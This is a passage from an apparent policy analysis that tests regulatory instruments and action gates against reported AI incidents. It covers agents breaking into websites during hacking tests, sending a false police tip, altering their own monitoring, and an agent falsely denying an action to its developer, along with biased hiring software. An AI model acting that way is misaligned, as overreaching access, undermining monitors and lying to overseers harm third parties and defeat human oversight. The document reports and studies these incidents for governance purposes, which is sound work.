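| Medicare portal | No effect, because health research is not a listed use (F) | Might have shortened the delay (J) | Would have shown that the model could break in, but not that it would (J) | Probably prevented it by limiting sites or files (J) |
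| False police tip | No effect, because sending the police a tip is not a listed use (F) | Anthropic had announced a certificate, and the tip went out anyway (F) | No effect, because the action took no dangerous ability (J) | A ban on forms would have prevented it (J); a later tool blocked it in a retest (F) |
| Hacking tests | No effect, because testing a model's hacking ability is not a listed use (F) | Probably prevented four incidents, if the audit covered the test partner (J) | Revealed the ability and caused the harm (F) | Probably prevented or limited it (J) |
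| Weakened monitoring | No effect, because writing software is not a listed use (F) | Might have found that agents could alter the monitor (J) | Might have given a warning (J) | Existing checks did not stop the agents (F); a gate beyond their reach probably would have (J) |
| Hiring software | Covers the use, but the EU duties have not begun (F); might have limited any bias (J) | Might have found it, if the auditor compared age groups (J) | No effect, because the usual tests do not cover discrimination (F) | Probably missed it (J) |

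Action gates do best in the table, partly because four of the five cases concern what agents did. If all five had concerned discrimination, gates would have looked nearly useless. Most of the facts in the table record that an instrument did not apply or did not work, while nearly every entry that credits an instrument with preventing harm is a judgement.

### Harm inside the developer

The police tip, the hacking tests and the weakened monitoring all happened inside a developer or a testing institute, where rules that start to apply at market entry have little force. Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data on whether it meets the Act's requirements.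 An agent that strays from a simulation onto a real company's website probably doesn't fit that definition.

Only a check on each new internal use, or on each action, would have come at the right time. Haiku 4.5 wrote to the Philadelphia police nine months after it went on sale in October 2025, so it had already gone through its release checks. The danger came from Anthropic's loose instructions and the live internet connection, so moving the check to an earlier date would not have been enough.

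California's law covers more of what happens inside the company than the EU's does. It requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents, including one in which a frontier model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI agent's false denial comes close to this definition, although one denial during a coding task may not show that much risk. Even if it qualified, a duty to report would only have recorded the incident.

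No test for catastrophic dangers would have revealed how an employer's software treats older applicants, which was the issue in the hiring cases. Two disputes are too few to establish a pattern, but this gap follows from what developers choose to test. The EU's high-risk list would not have covered the agent incidents, since none of the agents was performing a listed use when it caused trouble.

### What published incidents leave out

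Almost everything known about the four agent cases comes from companies that chose to publish it. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out the company's voluntary disclosure process in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, Google's Gemini model got into three companies' websites during a test, and Google disclosed this only after a newspaper asked. Cross reports that the White House's AI task force has since told companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately and called this "not optional". If companies comply, later samples of incidents should be less selective.

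Companies that search more thoroughly also find more incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its hacking tests and missed one of the four incidents. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review in an initial pass. The missed incident dated from January, and Anthropic found it in August. A company that never searched would have nothing to report and could appear safer.

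Relying on victims to notice incidents is a poor substitute for such a search. According to the Associated Press, the Philadelphia police found the false tip in their website's records only after Anthropic told them about it. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two incidents it rated "critical". Job applicants are even less able to notice a problem, because a rejection seldom comes with a reason.

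Few of these disclosures include how often the behaviour occurs. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic's October report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected. AISI does give a rate, nine runs in 43, but it comes from a single hacking challenge with the safeguards off, so it cannot show how often an office agent would misbehave.

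Harms that an instrument prevented are even harder to count. When a gate blocks a deletion, the event is recorded in a private log. If a company withdraws a hiring tool because it did badly on a bias test, there are no rejected applicants to count. No one can count the attacks that Anthropic may have prevented by withholding Mythos Preview, either. A list of incidents therefore shows the failures of capability tests and risk tiers much more clearly than their successes.

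Hindsight makes an instrument look better if nobody was using it at the time, because it is easy to describe the gate that would have stopped the police tip once the tip is public. Anthropic's new tooling has the same advantage, because the company knew about the incidents when it tested the tool on them. A fairer test would fix the gate's settings first, then try it on incidents that its designers had not seen and on a large sample of harmless actions. The harmless sample is needed because a gate that blocked every incident would look perfect in the table even if it also blocked half of the agent's ordinary work, which would soon lead users to switch it off.
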